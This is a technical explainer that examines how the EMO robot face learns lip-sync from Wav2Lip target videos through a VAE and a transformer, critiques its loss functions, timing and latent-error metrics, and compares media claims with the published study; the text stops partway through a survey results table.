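EMO's inverse self-model finds the motor positions from a picture of a mouth shape, and the target video provides these pictures frame by frame for a whole sentence.

Hu and colleagues don't name the speech synthesizer that turns the text into audio. At one point they cite a 2020 paper on speech synthesis for Wav2Lip, so they may have meant that citation for the synthesizer. The choice of synthesizer should have little effect on the lip movements, because every later step uses the audio, not the text.

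Wav2Lip then combines the audio with footage of the robot that the team already had from the motor babbling. The new video shows the same silicone face with a redrawn mouth. Human faces had to be rescaled for EVA 2.0, but this video needs no rescaling because the face is EMO's own.

The team made 5,173 of these synthetic frames for training, which is just under three minutes of video at 30 frames a second. Each new sentence needs a new target video.

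### How Wav2Lip redraws a mouth

Before Wav2Lip, some programs that fitted a mouth to a recording worked for only one person, such as Barack Obama, and needed hours of footage of that person. Others accepted any face but did well only with still pictures. In ordinary moving video, the lips were out of sync much of the time. Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, traced this problem to how the programs learned.

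Such a program trains on real videos of people talking. It covers the lower half of a face, redraws it to fit the sound, and compares the result with the original picture. But the lips make up less than 4% of the picture, so the program can score well by getting the cheeks, chin and background right. In an earlier program called LipGAN, the lips began to change shape only about halfway through training.

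Wav2Lip has a generator, which draws the face one frame at a time, and a separate network that checks whether the lips match the sound. The generator receives a picture of the face, a copy with the lower half blanked out, and a short segment of audio. The full picture shows whose face to draw, and the blanked copy shows how the head is turned. During training, the full picture comes from a different moment in the video than the blanked one, so the generator can't copy the correct mouth shape from it.

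The judge examines five frames in a row, along with the matching sound. At 25 frames a second, a common rate for video, that is a fifth of a second. One part of the judge turns the frames into a list of numbers, *v*, and another turns the sound into a list of the same length, *s*. The score is

*P* = (*v* · *s*) / (‖*v*‖ × ‖*s*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the arrows' lengths. Neither list contains negative numbers, so *P* runs from 0, for arrows at right angles, to 1, for arrows that point the same way. Suppose the lists had only two entries (the real ones are much longer). If *v* is (3, 4) and *s* is (4, 3), *P* is 24/25, or 0.96. If *s* is (4, 0), *P* falls to 12/20, or 0.6. The generator's penalty is the negative logarithm of *P*, which grows as the match gets worse. It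 is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

Prajwal and colleagues trained the judge on real videos, then froze its weights. In tests on matched and mismatched clips, it was right 91.6% of the time, while LipGAN's judge was right about 56% of the time, little better than chance. Part of the improvement came from using several frames, since a one-frame version of the new judge reached only 79.3%. Freezing the weights also helped. When the researchers let the five-frame judge keep learning from the generator's pictures, its accuracy fell to 73.6%. They think it had begun to detect flaws in the pictures instead of mismatches between the lips and the sound.

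### Claims about new faces, voices and languages

Both networks learned from the training portion of LRS2, about 29 hours of clips from British television. Prajwal and colleagues nevertheless present Wav2Lip as a program for any speaker, voice or language, and say it also works on computer-generated faces and synthetic voices. EMO depends on nearly all of these claims, because it has an artificial face, uses a synthetic voice and, in some tests, speaks a language other than English.

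There is fairly good evidence that Wav2Lip works with synthetic voices. Prajwal and colleagues machine-translated the speech in a set of videos, using about five languages in all, and had speech synthesizers read the translations. Fourteen people then rated how well the redrawn lips fitted the new sound. Wav2Lip averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for LipGAN and 4.83 for the original videos with their original sound. It scored slightly higher with recorded human voices, at 4.13 for dubbed clips and 4.24 for randomly paired sound. They acknowledge that there is room for improvement with synthetic speech.

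On the LRS2 test clips, Wav2Lip's lips scored better than the lips in real videos on an automatic measure of how closely lips fit the sound. That score can't be taken literally, because the measure uses a network closely related to Wav2Lip's judge. The generator had in effect been trained to do well on a similar test, so the human ratings are the better guide.

There is less evidence that Wav2Lip works on artificial faces than on real ones. Prajwal and colleagues show computer-generated characters in a demonstration video, but the ratings cover videos of real people, and a silicone robot face differs from both. Hu and colleagues print synthesized frames next to photographs of the robot saying the same words, which shows that Wav2Lip can produce usable pictures of EMO. They don't report a separate test of how well those pictures match the sound.

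### What has overtaken Wav2Lip

Wav2Lip was more than five years old when the EMO study appeared. Most of its leading successors use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. In *ComplexSync*, Cai, Ma and Huang (2026) list LatentSync, KeySync and OmniSync among the diffusion programs. They write that the older generation of programs produces realistic texture but often performs poorly at high resolution.

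The many steps make diffusion slow, a serious drawback for a robot in conversation. Cai and colleagues trained their own program that works in a single step and produces more than 70 frames a second, over twice the rate EMO needs. Lip-sync video has also moved into commercial use. Landymore (2026), in *Amazon Deploying AI Tech That Forces Actors' Mouths to Match Dubbed Dialogue*, reported in September that Amazon was launching a feature that fits actors' lips to a dubbed soundtrack.

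Hu and colleagues used a different program, an open-source lip-sync package called Heygem, to make the reference clips for their survey of human viewers. They don't explain the change.

### Where the YouTube videos fit

Columbia Engineering's announcement doesn't mention Wav2Lip and instead credits "hours of YouTube videos" of people talking and singing.

Hu and colleagues mention neither YouTube nor any collection of human footage in their paper. They define two datasets, one pairing images of the robot with motor commands and the other pairing Wav2Lip's frames with sound. The data they released fit this description and consist of the robot's images and commands, the synthesized videos of its face, and the synthesized clips for the survey.

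The 2024 EMO learned from videos of people, and *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* includes the training data for its predictions. The 2026 release includes nothing similar, which is evidence against a second network trained on YouTube videos. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a team can use videos it has no right to republish.

Published accounts differ on the order of the training and the language of the videos. In an email quoted in The Debrief's *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*, Lipson wrote that the AI learns "by watching humans and then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing". Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?*, which draws on an interview with him, also puts the videos before the mirror, but the announcement puts them after it. Science News Explores reports that the videos were all in English, while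 Live Science describes people talking in different languages.

"Watching humans" most likely refers loosely to Wav2Lip, which learned from hours of footage of people talking. The order Lipson gives would then make sense, since Wav2Lip was trained first, the robot's recordings came later, and the software compares the two. But Wav2Lip's training footage was speech from television, which doesn't explain the singing. Prajwal and colleagues did download videos from YouTube, but for testing. The story may also come partly from the 2024 robot.

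The team may have trained or adjusted a lip-sync program on YouTube videos and left this out of the paper, or done so for a demonstration outside the study. None of these accounts identifies the videos or gives an exact number of hours. Thephrase "learned by watching YouTube" is unsupported as a description of the published experiment.

### Human footage for the sounds, robot footage for the motors

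The published design splits the learning into two parts. For the word "blue", Wav2Lip supplies the link between the sound /b/ and closed lips, which it learned from footage of people on British television. EMO learned from recordings of itself which motor positions match a picture of closed lips. The network that commands the motors receives no sound, so the paper's abstract is right that the robot infers lip movements "directly from speech audio" only if the robot is taken to include Wav2Lip.

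Splitting the problem in two made the project much easier. To learn both connections from the robot alone, the team would have needed recordings of EMO already speaking correctly, and those didn't exist. Wav2Lip supplied the missing examples, so nobody had to pose the face by hand.

It also affects how to interpret the tests in other languages. The robot's own networks only have to match pictures of mouths, which they can do in any language. But whether the mouth looks right to a French or Korean speaker depends first on Wav2Lip, which was trained on English-language television. A robot could follow its target closely in every language and still shape its lips like an English speaker's when it speaks French.

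The networks in the published system don't learn from the people EMO talks to, although Lipson promised in the announcement that "the more it interacts with humans, the better it will get". Matching mouth shapes more closely to sounds would require a better lip-sync program. The team could replace Wav2Lip without repeating all the babbling, but it would probably have to retrain the VAE, which had learned to handle Wav2Lip's pictures in particular.

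### The song and the album "hello world_"

EMO sings in the same way, except that the audio comes from a music generator instead of a speech synthesizer. Hu and colleagues report that they fed the pipeline an English song generated by Suno, a music platform. The pipeline then made a target video and moved the robot's lips to match.

EMO's lip-sync system can't compose music or produce a voice. For the song in the study, Suno did both and EMO mimed to the recording. The Creative Machines Lab's web page for the album *hello world_* gives the robot a larger role. It presents the song under the line "A robot Composes a song and sings it" and describes it as one of a dozen "composed and performed by the AI". The album is credited to EMO, "who sings about its experiences as a new robot". Neither the paper nor the album page explains who chose the subject or how much of the lyrics a person wrote.

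The singer in the lyrics calls itself a replica and wants "to feel emotionally", while the speaker in ChatGPT's test sentence about self-awareness denies having emotions. EMO can mouth both equally well because the words reach its motors only as a series of mouth shapes.

The song is also a harder test than ordinary speech, which is what Wav2Lip learned from. Singers hold vowels longer, and instruments can cover the voice. Hu and colleagues don't mention separating the voice from the music. They present the song as a video demonstration and report no measurement of how well the lips followed it, so it shows only that the pipeline accepts singing.

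### When the target is wrong

The software treats the target video as correct, so if Wav2Lip leaves a small gap between the lips for a /b/, a robot that copies the frame perfectly will leave the gap too. The robot's trouble with "B" and "W" could therefore come from the target, the motor commands or the mechanism. The paper doesn't separate these causes, and its main measure of error can't, because it compares the robot with the target, so an accurate copy of a bad target scores well.

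The original footage could also cause mistakes. When Wav2Lip redraws a frame, it receives the original frame as well, including the mouth. Cai and colleagues say lip-sync programs can carry over unwanted movement from such images, a fault they call leakage. EMO's footage came from babbling, so any movement that leaked through would be unrelated to the sentence. Hu and colleagues don't report checking for this.

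Prajwal and colleagues found that their strict lip-sync check sometimes left the redrawn area slightly blurry. They added a network that penalises unrealistic pictures, which made the faces sharper but the synchronization slightly worse, and they released both versions. The EMO paper doesn't specify which one the team used. A little blur matters less for a robot than for a film because nobody has to watch the target video, but it would matter if it hid the upper teeth resting on the lower lip, which distinguish an /f/ from a merely open mouth.

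Wav2Lip also draws without any information about what EMO's motors can do, so the target may include shapes that the robot can't form.

Timing is another weakness. Speakers can start shaping their lips for a sound up to 300 milliseconds early, but Wav2Lip's judge covers only 200 milliseconds at a time, so it can't reward a movement that prepares for a sound more than 200 milliseconds away. Hu and colleagues list the missing preparation as one of the system's shortcomings and propose adding a module trained on sound, video and motor commands recorded together.

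Finally, making a video takes time. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROSE* that generating pictures and then working back to motor commands "adds latency and artifacts", and their own robot face skips the video. They have a rival system to promote, but their objection is reasonable, because Wav2Lip generates an image of the whole face and the VAE then discards almost all of it.

Hu and colleagues describe EMO as speaking and singing in real time, but they don't report how long it takes to make a target video or how long the robot waits between receiving a sentence and moving its lips. The computer can prepare the video for a finished song in advance. In conversation, the robot would have to wait before every reply, unless it began speaking while the computer was still drawing the rest of the sentence. That would work only if the computer could draw frames at least as fast as the robot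 used them.

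## Turning the target video into motor commands

When EMO speaks, the VAE reduces each frame of the target video to a latent vector, and the FAT turns these vectors into motor commands. At an earlier stage, Hu and colleagues also used the VAE to select which commands from the random babbling were useful for speech.

### How the VAE describes a face

Kingma and Welling introduced this kind of network in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It has an encoder, which produces the latent vector, and a decoder, which redraws the picture from it.

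An ordinary autoencoder gives each picture one fixed list. A VAE's encoder gives a range for each number instead, in the form of a mean μ and a variance σ². For EMO, that makes 16 means and 16 variances. During training, the computer draws each number at random from its range:

*z* = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the decoder has to redraw the same picture from slightly different numbers each time, it learns to produce similar faces from nearby points.

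The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the general form:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL penalty

For EMO, the reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original picture and the redrawn one. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty measures how far each range is from the standard bell curve. For a single latent number it is

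½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. It rises to 2 if μ moves to 2, and to about 1.8 if μ stays at 0 but σ shrinks to 0.1. This discourages the encoder from placing a picture far from the centre or giving it too narrow a range. Without the penalty, the encoder could shrink every range almost to a point and scatter the pictures widely, leaving gaps that don't represent any face. With too strong a penalty, every picture would get nearly the same description and the mouth shape would be lost. Hu and colleagues set the balance with scaling factors whose values they don't give.

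The reconstruction error treats every part of the picture equally, so a narrow gap between the lips counts for little because it occupies very few pixels. Prajwal and colleagues found the same weakness in older lip-sync programs. Fu and colleagues added a separate error for the mouth and eye regions to the VAE of their own robot face, so that fine movements there would count for more. Hu and colleagues do not describe such an addition, but their camera filmed the lips, so most of what changed from frame to frame was presumably the mouth.

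When EMO speaks, only the encoder has any work to do. The robot's real face takes the place of the redrawn picture.

### One space for real and synthesized frames

The VAE has to encode both photographs of the real robot and frames that Wav2Lip has altered. Only the photographs come with motor commands. If the encoder gave a real closed mouth and a synthesized closed mouth very different numbers, the robot could not use the commands for the real one to imitate the synthesized one.

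Hu and colleagues trained the VAE in two stages. They first used only 20,000 real frames, which taught it to represent the robot's possible faces accurately. They then added 5,173 synthetic frames, about a fifth of the total, and continued training. Without this second stage, the encoder might have reacted unpredictably to the blur or small texture differences in Wav2Lip's frames.

The second stage could also have disturbed what the VAE learned in the first. To guard against this, the team used the first version as a reference and tried to keep the new latent vectors close to the old ones. They describe this as an objective, but their description of the loss includes only the reconstruction error and the KL penalty, so it is unclear whether they built the distance between the vectors into the training or only checked it afterwards. They don't report the distances.

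Even if the real frames kept their positions, the VAE might have misplaced the synthesized frames relative to them. For example, one of its 16 numbers could partly encode whether a picture came from Wav2Lip, which would shift all the synthesized frames in the same direction. The low error scores in the next section are evidence against a large shift, because they measure the distance between target frames and real frames in this same space.

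Fu and colleagues had a harder problem because they wanted to represent people, digital characters and a robot in one latent space. Their VAE encodes a face's identity separately from its movement, and only the movement goes to the motors. EMO's software needs that separation less because it compares two versions of a single face.

### From babbling to speech in four rounds

Because recorded and target frames share one latent space, the software can find the recorded frame of the robot's face that best matches a target frame. It encodes the target frame, measures the distance from its latent vector to that of every recorded frame, and keeps the motor command paired with the nearest one.

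Suppose a latent vector had two numbers instead of 16, and the target frame's vector was (0.6, 0.2). Three recorded frames might compare with it like this (the numbers are invented):

| Recorded frame | Latent vector | Distance from target | Jaw command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.86 | 14° |
| B | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.14 | 4° |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.32 | 9° |

The distance is Euclidean, the straight-line distance between two points. For frame B, each number differs from the target's by 0.1, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Frame B is the nearest, so the software saves its motor commands, including 4° for the jaw. With 16 numbers, the calculation adds up 16 squares instead of two. Comparing all 5,173 synthesized frames with 20,000 real ones would take about 103 million such calculations, which is not much for a modern computer.

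Doing this for every frame of a target video produces a series of commands that should make the robot roughly mouth the sentence. The result is rough at first because the random babbling may not include a mouth shape close to the "oo" in "blue", for example.

Hu and colleagues improved the matches by repeating the process. They write that Gaussian noise (small random changes, mostly near zero) "added to the data" provided variety, and that each round refined the dataset. They don't say whether they added the noise to the commands, the pictures or the latent vectors. The robot probably performed the selected commands with small random changes while the camera filmed it, and the next round of matching searched the new recordings, since searching the same recordings again would only return the same frames.

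Under that reading, suppose the target shows lips 7 mm apart and the best frame from the babbling shows them 5 mm apart, with the jaw at 4°. The robot tries nearby jaw positions, and 6° gives an opening of 7.5 mm. The next round selects that frame and varies it, and 5.7° may come closer still. These numbers are invented too. This repeats for every shape in the target videos, so the recordings gradually fill with closed, rounded and half-open mouths in the proportions needed for speech, while faces never used in speech drop out.

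The team stopped after four rounds because the results were "satisfactory". They don't report how close the matches were after each round, so it is hard to tell whether fewer rounds would have been enough or more would have been better. The method also uses the VAE's 16 numbers to measure how closely two mouths match, so more rounds would not correct a difference that those numbers missed.

### Why EMO doesn't match frames while it talks

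For each frame, the robot could simply use the motor command recorded with the most similar face, but several commands can produce almost the same picture. For example, if the lips are closed in three successive target frames, the best match for the first might have the jaw at 2°, the second at 7° with the lower lip raised to compensate, and the third at 2° again. Each picture would be right, but the jaw would drop and rise again within a tenth of a second, tugging at the skin.

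The FAT avoids this jitter by considering a short sequence. Like the VAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but these handle commands and latent vectors instead of pictures. At time *t*:

- the encoder takes the last two commands, *A*ₜ₋₂ and *A*ₜ₋₁;
- the decoder takes the latent vectors of the current and next target frames, *L*ₜ and *L*ₜ₊₁;
- the output is the current and next commands, *A*ₜ and *A*ₜ₊₁.

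The paper's diagram of the FAT shows it this way, but one passage in the text has "two future latent vectors" instead. If a command has one number for each of the mouth's ten degrees of freedom, the network takes in 52 numbers and outputs 20.

The FAT first expands each command or latent vector into a longer list of numbers and adds a code for its place in the sequence to preserve the order. It then applies attention, the operation that defines a transformer. For each item, it calculates how much weight to give the others and combines them using those weights. In the example with the closed lips, the last two commands had the jaw near 2°. The motors move gradually in the training recordings, so the network will tend to choose a closed mouth with the jaw still near 2° over an equally good one at 7°. It also works out two commands together from two successive target frames, so the second has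 to follow sensibly from the first.

Unlike matching, the FAT can output commands that the robot has never tried. For example, it can output 5.3° even if the recordings contain only 5° and 6°.

Relying on past commands also has drawbacks. During training, the two previous commands come from a recording and are always correct. When the robot talks, they are presumably the network's own earlier outputs, so a mistake in one frame can carry over into the next, although each new target frame helps correct the mouth's shape. Motors also move only a little between most frames, so the network can get a fairly good score by nearly repeating the last command. This makes movement smooth, but it would make a /b/ less distinct, because the lips have to close and part again within a few frames.

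### Playing the recordings backwards

The FAT learned from the same 20,000 real frames as the VAE. The team doubled them to 40,000 by adding a reversed copy of each recording. In the copy, the frames and commands both run backwards, so an opening mouth becomes a closing one. The copies contain no new faces, but they give the network twice as many movements to learn from.

Reversing a recording works perfectly only if the face looks the same at a given command whether the mouth is opening or closing. Soft skin and small motors probably don't behave that way. For example, if the picture lags one frame behind the command, the mouth in the original recording reaches 10° one frame after the jaw command does. In the reversed copy, the mouth appears to move one frame before the command that caused it.

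From the original recordings, the FAT could learn that commands have to run slightly ahead of the picture to make up for the lag, and use the next target frame to decide when to start. In the reversed copies, commands run behind the picture, so a network trained on equal amounts of both may learn no lead at all. The effect is negligible if EMO's face responds within a few milliseconds. Hu and colleagues mention lag as a general difficulty for robot faces, but they report neither its size in EMO nor a comparison with a network trained only on the original frames.

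### A loss that favours closed lips

While training the FAT, the computer compares each predicted command with the one in the recording. The first part of the loss is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the mistakes:

MAE = (1/*N*) Σ |*A* − *A*ₚ|

*A* is the recorded command, *A*ₚ is the prediction, and the sum runs over the *N* frames of a sequence. The formula penalizes a mouth that is slightly too open as much as one that is slightly too tightly shut. But viewers notice a small gap between the lips more easily than a little extra pressure, at least for /b/, /p/ and /m/.

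The team therefore added a closure loss for three motors, those of the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw. With *u*, *l* and *j* for their recorded positions, and *u*ₚ, *l*ₚ and *j*ₚ for the predicted ones, it is

closure = *k*₀ Σ max(0, *u*ₚ − *u*) + *k*₁ Σ max(0, *l* − *l*ₚ) + *k*₂ Σ max(0, *j* − *j*ₚ)

The expression max(0, *x*) equals *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise, so each motor adds to the closure loss only when it errs in one direction. The order of subtraction is different for the upper lip. This makes sense if a larger number means a higher position for all three motors, because the upper lip closes by moving down while the lower lip and jaw close by moving up. The constants *k*₀, *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how much each motor counts. The total is

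total loss = MAE + λ × closure

where λ sets the weight of the closure loss as a whole.

This example uses invented numbers to compare two predictions for one frame of a /b/. All three *k* values are 1, λ is 0.5, and both predictions are exactly right for the other seven motors. One prediction leaves the lips slightly apart, and the other presses them together too hard.

| | Recorded position | Prediction too open | Prediction too tight |
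|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lip | 20 | 23 | 17 |
| Lower lip | 70 | 66 | 74 |
| Jaw | 80 | 78 | 82 |
| Sum of absolute errors | | 9 | 9 |
| Closure loss | | 9 | 0 |
| Total loss | | 13.5 | 9 |

Both predictions miss by the same amounts, 3, 4 and 2, but the open mouth gets a 50% larger penalty. The tight mouth is still penalized for its ordinary errors, so training doesn't push the network to clamp the lips shut.

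Hu and colleagues describe the closure loss as a way to bring the lips together for /b/, /p/ and /m/. But as printed, the formula applies to every frame, including those with open vowels, and the FAT receives no information about which sound is playing. The loss therefore favors a less open mouth whenever the input fits several possible openings. Suppose five recorded frames look identical but have jaw openings of 0°, 1°, 2°, 3° and 4°. With the ordinary error alone, the best single guess is the middle value, 2°. If each degree of excess opening is penalized three times as much as a degree of excess closing, the best guess is 1°.

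This preference is most useful when the lips are already touching and the network has to estimate how hard to press them together. It may also make the mouth open slightly less than it should for an "ah", but that is probably a worthwhile tradeoff.

The strength of the preference in EMO depends on λ and the three *k* values. Neither the paper nor Hu and colleagues' description of their data repository gives these values. They are more likely to be in the separate archive with the code and the trained model. The weights are also hard to guess from the formulas, because the MAE is an average over frames while the closure loss is a sum, so the balance between them also changes with the length of the training sequence.

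The closure loss did not eliminate the robot's difficulty with "B", which Lipson mentioned in Columbia Engineering's announcement. It also does not specifically help with "W", because it leaves out the motors at the corners of the mouth.

### How far ahead the lips have to move

Hu and colleagues write that people typically begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound, or two to nine frames at 30 frames a second. The FAT receives the current target frame and the next one, so it has only 33 milliseconds of lookahead. It produces two commands at each step, and Hu and colleagues don't explain whether the robot carries out both or only the first. If the robot carries out both, half of its commands have no lookahead, because the FAT produces the second command in each pair without any information about the frame after it.

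In *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech* (2009), one source for the human figures, Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues used recordings of American English speakers with small markers on their lips, tracked 146 times a second. For consonants at the start of a word, they measured the time from when the lips were half closed to when the sound began. It averaged 137 milliseconds for /m/, 195 for /p/, 205 for /b/ and 240 for /f/. Between two vowels, as in "aba", the interval was just under 130 milliseconds for /m/, /p/ and /b/, and 188 for /f/.

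Schwartz and Savariaux (2014), in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech*, objected to how other researchers used these results. In "apa", they point out, a listener can hear the lips closing before the burst of the /p/, because the first vowel changes and fades. Measuring from the start of the closing movement to the burst therefore compares a visible event with the wrong audible one. When they compared visible closing with audible closing, and visible opening with audible opening, in syllables spoken by one French speaker, the lips led the loudness of the voice by about 35 milliseconds on average as they closed and not at all as they opened.

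They found that the lips move well before the sound in two situations. After a silence, the lips have to close silently before the first /p/, which took 200 to 400 milliseconds in their recordings of separate syllables. Between an "ee" and an "oo", a speaker can start rounding the lips 100 to 300 milliseconds before the "oo", during consonants such as /s/ or /t/ that leave the lips free.

Their only speaker was slow, at about 800 milliseconds a syllable, and one person's speech can't show how much people vary. But the distinction is sound, and it makes EMO's task look easier. In the middle of a sentence, lips and voice mostly change together, so a program that generates the mouth shape from the current sound will usually be close. The hard cases are the first sound after a pause and early lip rounding.

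The FAT doesn't have to infer this preparation, because the video it follows may already contain it. Wav2Lip was trained on videos of real people, whose lips start closing before a /b/. In Prajwal and colleagues' public code, the speech segment for each frame starts at that frame and lasts about a fifth of a second. That is long enough to include a /b/ 130 milliseconds away, so Wav2Lip can start closing the lips in time, but too short to include a rounded vowel 300 milliseconds away. The target video therefore probably supplies most of the preparation for bilabial sounds but only the last part of a long, early rounding. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has published measurements of lip timing in EMO's target videos.

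If the audio file begins with a /p/, the video has no earlier frames in which the lips could close. A short silence at the start of the audio would provide those frames.

The FAT's single frame of look-ahead has to cover the robot's delay, the time between a command and the movement of the skin. If that delay is longer than 33 milliseconds, the lips will be late even when the target is perfect. A constant delay would be easy to correct by playing the sound slightly later. If the delay varied with the movement, for example if pushing the corners forward took longer than raising the jaw, correcting it would need a network that had learned how the delay varies.

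To reduce the remaining timing errors, Hu and colleagues propose an extra module trained on sound, video and motor commands recorded together. Neither of their present datasets combines all three. EMO could now make such recordings by using the current system to speak while a camera and microphone record it. Software could then measure how late each lip closure came and learn to send the command for it earlier.

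They also suggest more training data and greater "context depth", which presumably means giving the networks more frames at once. For a prepared sentence or a song, the whole target video exists before the robot starts, so the FAT could receive nine future frames as easily as one. In live conversation, each extra frame could add up to 33 milliseconds to the delay. Fu and colleagues instead look further ahead in the sound. Their program uses audio from before and after each frame and generates the movements for a whole sequence together.

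## How well the lips matched the speech

The paper's main measure of success is the latent error, the difference between EMO's real face and the target video it was trying to match. For test material, Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT write three short passages in which a chatbot discusses its own nature. They call each one a sentence, though the passages run to between two and four. EMO spoke them in front of a camera, and the VAE reduced every frame of the recording and of the target video to 16 numbers. The error for one frame is

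latent error = (1/16) Σ (*L*′ − *L*)²

where *L*′ is a number from the target frame, *L* is the matching number from the robot's frame, and the sum runs over all 16. The score for a passage is the average over its frames, and zero would be a perfect match.

The team compared EMO's method with five baselines. The landmark baseline outlines the lips in each target frame and picks the recorded robot image with the most similar outline. The amplitude baseline opens the jaw wider when the sound is louder and moves nothing else. Random selection draws commands from the 20,000 recorded frames. The last two are EMO's own performance, shifted from the target by 0.033 or 0.5 seconds.

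| Mean latent error | Passage 1 (327 frames) | Passage 2 (702 frames) | Passage 3 (444 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Shifted by 0.033 s | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Shifted by 0.5 s | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
| Landmark baseline | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random selection | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Amplitude baseline | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

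EMO's method had the lowest error on all three passages. The landmark baseline's error was about 30 times as large, and the amplitude baseline's was 45 to 65 times as large.

The paper twice gives the shorter time shift as 0.33 seconds in its discussion of the results, but the table and the description of the baselines give 0.033 seconds, which is one frame at 30 frames a second. The smaller figure is almost certainly right. A mouth can finish one syllable and start the next in a third of a second, so a shift that long should produce nearly as much error as the half-second shift, but the table shows less than a fifth as much for the shorter shift.

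The slip matters because Hu and colleagues cite the "0.33-s" result as evidence that precise timing is crucial. A delay of a third of a second would certainly bother people, but a delay of one frame (33 milliseconds) probably wouldn't. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998) draws on viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. On average, viewers began to notice a mismatch when the sound was about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. A 33-millisecond shift is below both limits, yet it raised EMO's latent error by a factor of 3.5 to 4.8.

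The one-frame shift also helps estimate the robot's delay. If EMO's skin had consistently moved one frame behind the target, the unshifted error would have been about 0.05. It was about 0.013, so the average lag was probably less than a frame. This assumes that the team compared the two videos as recorded, since aligning them first would have removed any constant delay from the results.

### What a low latent error means

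The scores are good evidence that EMO's motors and skin can keep up with a target video at speaking speed. The worst frame in the three passages had an error of 0.054, about the same as the average error after the one-frame shift. This is a considerable achievement for a soft face with ten interacting degrees of freedom.

But the calculation doesn't use the audio, so it can't show whether the target video fits the speech. There is some reason to doubt that it always does. Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025), in *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, compared 17 programs that animate faces, including Wav2Lip. One of their measures checks how closely the opening of the mouth follows the loudness of the voice, and a program that matches real speakers scores 1. Wav2Lip scored lowest, at 0.88, and all the others scored at least 0.94. The measure covers only how far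 the mouth opens, and the tests used human faces, so it doesn't show how well Wav2Lip rounds EMO's lips.

The comparison also favours EMO's method. The FAT works from the target's latent vectors, so it matches the measured quantity almost directly. The landmark baseline matches the outline of the lips instead, and Prajwal and colleagues found that lip landmarks "can be quite inaccurate on generated faces". The nearest-latent-vector search that the team used to refine its training data would have been a closer rival, but they didn't include it, so the test doesn't show how much the FAT improves on looking up the best recorded frame. Hu and colleagues also don't say whether the Wav2Lip frames used in training included these three passages.

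A rough calculation suggests that a robot that didn't move its lips at all would probably have beaten both the landmark and the amplitude baselines on this measure. If a number is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, two values picked at random have an average squared difference of 2, but the average squared difference from the midpoint is only 1. Staying at the average thus produces half the error of moving at random. Mouth positions half a second apart are largely unrelated, so the half-second shift resembles random but realistic movement. By this reasoning, a mouth frozen in its average shape would score about 0.15 to 0.18. The rhythm of speech may make positions half a second apart somewhat related, but the relationship would have to be strong to change the conclusion.

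This also makes it less surprising that the amplitude baseline did worse than random selection. Hu and colleagues explain that random selection at least draws on recordings full of speech-like mouth shapes, while the amplitude baseline moves only the jaw. The individual frames support this. The amplitude baseline's best frame in any passage had an error of 0.156, almost three times that of EMO's worst. It never came close to the target, even when the jaw must have been open by about the right amount, probably because the rest of the mouth stayed in a position the target rarely used, which added to the error in every frame.

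### One sentence in each of eleven languages

The team then had EMO speak one sentence each in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. It spoke English twice, once in a woman's voice and once in an older man's. The mean latent error for each of the other ten languages fell within the error bars for the woman's English sentence. The errors for Russian and Chinese varied slightly more from frame to frame, and the man's voice caused no notable drop in performance.

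Those error bars are wide, and they show the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual frames around the mean) rather than the uncertainty in the mean. In the first of the three English passages, for example, the mean was 0.0140 and the standard deviation 0.0091, so bars drawn the same way would run from 0.0049 to 0.0231. A language with 60% more error than English would still fall within that range.

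The sample is also smaller than the number of frames suggests. Hu and colleagues count each video frame as one observation, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and all the frames for a language come from a single sentence. If the Russian sentence happened to contain many difficult lip movements, the results would look the same as if the robot had difficulty with Russian in general.

The result shows that none of these sentences took EMO far outside the range of mouth shapes it could copy. But the target shapes came from Wav2Lip, which was trained on English-language television. English lacks the French vowel in "tu", which combines the tongue position of "ee" with the rounded lips of "oo". If Wav2Lip drew "tu" with the spread lips of "tee", EMO would still score well for copying it. Such mistakes could even make the test easier, because the target would contain only mouth shapes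 EMO had already practised for English.

The paper's abstract describes the outcome as "enabling robot speech articulation in 10 languages unseen during training". It is safer to say that EMO could follow Wav2Lip's videos in ten more languages about as well as in English. Testing the abstract's claim would require having native speakers judge the lip movements or comparing them with film of native speakers. Live Science went further than the paper, reporting that EMO synchronized its lips "near-perfectly" in ten languages.

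### What 1,300 people chose

Hu and colleagues also asked 1,300 online workers, recruited through Amazon, to judge the lips. They cut recordings of the three English passages into 13 clips of two to seven seconds. Each worker judged one clip, so every clip received 100 votes.

The screen showed four videos at once. The top one was a synthesized reference of EMO's face speaking the words, made with Heygem. The three below it showed the physical robot performing the same words, one each for EMO's method, the amplitude baseline and the landmark baseline. The camera was about 30 degrees to one side, to make forward lip movements easier to see. Each video repeated the clip five times, and people could replay it before choosing one of the three performances.

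| Method chosen | Everyone (1,300) | Women (703) | Men (595) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's method | 812 (62.46%) | 384 (54.6%) | 426 (71.6%) |
| Amplitude baseline | 301 (23.15%) | 183 (26.0%) | 118 (19.8%) |
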